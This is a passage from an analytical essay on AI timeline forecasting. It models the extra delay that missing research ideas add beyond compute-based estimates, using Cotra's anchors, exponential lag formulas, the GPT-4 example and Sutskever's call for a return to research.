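where G is the factor by which the idea reduces the compute required and g is the yearly growth of effective compute without it.

This maximum is large when G is large. Cotra's anchor for a brain-sized network that learns from short tasks is about 10^32 FLOP. Her evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, is about 10^41. If training the brain-sized network depended on an idea nobody had, and the only alternative was to repeat something like evolution, developers would need a billion times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, that would take another 13 years. Growth would probably slow before then, because spending can't keep rising so fast. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

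An idea that gives AI a new ability is an extreme case, since no affordable amount of compute can replace it. Past efficiency trends are a poor guide to when it will arrive, because they mostly measure how much less compute newer systems need to do what older ones already did. In Cotra's main source, for example, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. A forecaster who thinks AI lacks an ability of this kind should add a separate delay for it, which would not count the same ideas twice.

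### The expected delay from one idea

Let the compute threshold be the date when the finished system becomes affordable, and suppose that an idea it needs becomes ripe r years earlier. If researchers find such ideas at a constant rate, lags have an exponential distribution with some mean, m. The chance that the idea is still missing at the threshold is e^(−r/m). If it is, the average further wait is m years, because at a constant rate the years already spent searching don't bring the discovery any closer. The expected added delay is therefore

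m e^(−r/m).

The inputs in this table are invented.

| Mean lag | Ripe at the threshold | Ripe 5 years before | Ripe 10 years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 0.2 years | Under 0.1 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 30 years | 30 years | 25.4 years | 21.5 years |

With a five-year head start, a mean lag of two years adds about two months, while a mean lag of ten years adds about six years. Making the mean lag five times as long therefore makes the added delay 37 times as long. Forecasters who agree about compute can still get very different dates if they disagree about lags.

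The delay can also differ widely from its average. With a mean lag of ten years and a five-year head start, there is a 39 per cent chance of no delay, an even chance of a delay of less than two years, and a 10 per cent chance of one of more than 18 years. If the date of the threshold is certain, forecasters should move a median forecast about two years later and an average forecast six years later.

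Faster growth in compute shortens the head start. Suppose researchers can test an idea with a thousandth of the effective compute that the finished system needs. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, researchers would have 5.4 years to find the idea before compute reaches the threshold. At 10.7-fold a year, they would have 2.9 years. If the mean lag is five years, the expected delay rises from 1.7 to 2.8 years. The system still arrives earlier than it would have with slower growth, but missing ideas account for a larger share of the wait.

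Faster growth in compute also makes errors about the compute requirement less important. A tenfold error in the requirement changes the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster one. In her interview with Filan, Cotra said her estimates of the requirement covered about 22 powers of ten, which corresponds to about 40 years of growth at the slower rate and 21 at the faster one. Faster growth in compute does not shorten a ten-year wait for an idea.

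### Several ideas and a slow tail

An exponential distribution with a short mean leaves out the very late ideas that appear in the historical record. Potter's study of historic inventions put 18 per cent of them more than a century after they became possible. Suppose that AI needs three new ideas and that each independently has an 18 per cent chance of being very late. The chance that at least one of them is late is

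1 − 0.82³ = 45 per cent.

To turn this into a delay, we need to assume how late the slow ideas are. Suppose they have a mean lag of 30 years and the others have a mean lag of two. Suppose also that all three ideas become ripe five years before the threshold, and that researchers can look for them all at once. The chance of no delay is then 48 per cent and the median delay is less than five months, but the mean delay is 13 years. A forecaster could therefore correctly say that missing ideas will probably add very little, or that they will add more than a decade on average.

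The 45 per cent figure assumes that AI needs all three ideas. If any one would be enough, a long delay would require all three to be late, which has only a 0.6 per cent chance. Whether ideas can replace one another therefore matters at least as much as how often they are late.

The three lags may not be independent. If a shared blind spot in the field means that either all three ideas are late or none is, the chance that at least one is late falls from 45 to 18 per cent. The historical figure may also be too high for AI, since many of the inventions in Potter's study became possible when far fewer people were looking for them.

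### What the GPT-4 example measures

Barnett and colleagues estimate a two-year lag for GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train it became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

The 2020 date is approximate. If compute was growing 3.6-fold a year and the estimate of available compute was off by that factor, the true lag could be one year or three. The date also depends on what "available" means, because enough chips may exist in the world before any one company can buy them, connect them and supply them with power.

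The example also measures the wrong thing. GPT-4 is a transformer, like GPT-3 before it. OpenAI may have needed smaller improvements after GPT-3, but the main ideas were older than the compute. The two years were mostly the time it took to scale up, which would include raising money, obtaining chips, preparing data and running the training. We can include this time, S, in the date of arrival:

T(arrival) = max[T(idea), T(means)] + S.

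GPT-4 suggests that S was about two years. A forecast based on the world's supply of chips could therefore be two years too early even if no ideas were missing. Cotra's model may already include some of this time, since it estimates how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run. Adding all of S to her date could then count part of the delay twice.

The example doesn't help us choose between a mean lag of two years and one of ten, because GPT-4 didn't require a new idea on the scale of the transformer. The five-year wait for the transformer is a better test.

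### Why future lags could be shorter

The field now has far more researchers and money than it did in 2012. Suppose an idea would take ten years on average at today's level of effort. If effort stays constant, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone finds it within 6.9 years and a 90 per cent chance within 23 years. If effort doubles every two years, these times fall to 3.5 and 6.3 years. Growing effort therefore shortens long lags the most, provided that some of the new effort goes to the approach that needs the idea.

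AI systems could help as well. In his 2023 article for Epoch AI, Barnett reports that Davidson's model reaches full automation around 2040 with its default settings, and in 2053 when he turned off the effects of partial automation. The 13-year difference is the modeled effect of AI's help on overall progress. AI might speed up chip design and ordinary improvements without finding one particular idea any sooner. The public records that METR checked showed no clear speedup even in overall algorithmic progress.

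### Why the missing ideas may be harder to find

The ideas AI still lacks are the ones that earlier searches failed to find. Suppose that half of important ideas have a mean lag of two years and the other half ten years, and that we can't tell them apart in advance. When an idea becomes ripe, the expected wait is six years. If nobody has found it five years later, there is an 88 per cent chance that it belongs to the slower half, and the expected further wait has risen to nine years.

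Growing effort makes a failed search stronger evidence that an idea is hard to find. If effort doubles every two years, five years of searching equal about 13 years at the starting rate, so an idea still missing after that almost certainly belongs to the slower half. But by then effort is nearly six times its starting level, so even a slow idea has a 50% chance of being found within about another year. In this example, growth matters more than the bias. The result would be different if some ideas had a mean lag of 100 years, or if hardly any of the new effort went towards the missing idea.

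### Sutskever's case for a return to research

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, argued in late 2025 that AI lacks an important idea. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research. He did not expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform what AI could do. He thought current models were far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

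Sutskever has a stake in this argument, because he runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that relies on new research and has less money for compute than its largest rivals. But his claim, if correct, would justify a separate delay, because extrapolating the efficiency of existing methods won't show when a new method for better generalisation will arrive.

He also argued that research doesn't need the largest computers, and pointed out that AlexNet used two GPUs and the transformer no more than 64. If the missing idea can be tested on a similar scale by today's standards, many laboratories already have enough compute to try it. More chips might speed up their experiments, but when they find the idea would depend little on when the largest training run becomes affordable.

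Nobody has found the idea yet, but it is less clear whether that means it is hard to find. Sutskever thinks scaling drew companies into doing much the same thing. If so, few people may have been looking for alternatives, and their failure to find one is weaker evidence that finding one is hard. The wait could then be short once more researchers take up the problem.

The main reason to doubt Sutskever is that existing methods have kept improving. In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted that scaling laws had mostly held. He saw only two clear breaks in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one around 2024, when models began to use more compute for reasoning before they answered. He did not think the second was large enough to be the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had expected. Some years earlier, Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to be confident that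 a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, because neural networks had been among the leading approaches throughout the history of AI research.

This record is good evidence that progress on measured tasks can continue without a new paradigm. It is weaker evidence about generalisation, because Sutskever's complaint was partly that models do much better on tests than in ordinary work. A forecaster who shares his view would want to see whether larger models need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar job, and whether they still do it well when the details change.

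Yudkowsky expected people to find something better than deep learning if it would otherwise take until the 2050s. AI arrives by whichever route is ready first, so a missing idea causes a long delay only if existing methods are also slow or can't get there at all. If existing methods would take T years and a new idea that works immediately has an average wait of m years, the expected time until one of them succeeds is

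m(1 − e^(−T/m)).

Suppose existing methods would take 30 years if they work. If the average wait for the idea is ten years, the expected time is 9.5 years, compared with ten if existing methods never succeed, so whether deep learning eventually works makes little difference. If the average wait is 50 years, the expected time is about 23 years when existing methods work and 50 when they don't.
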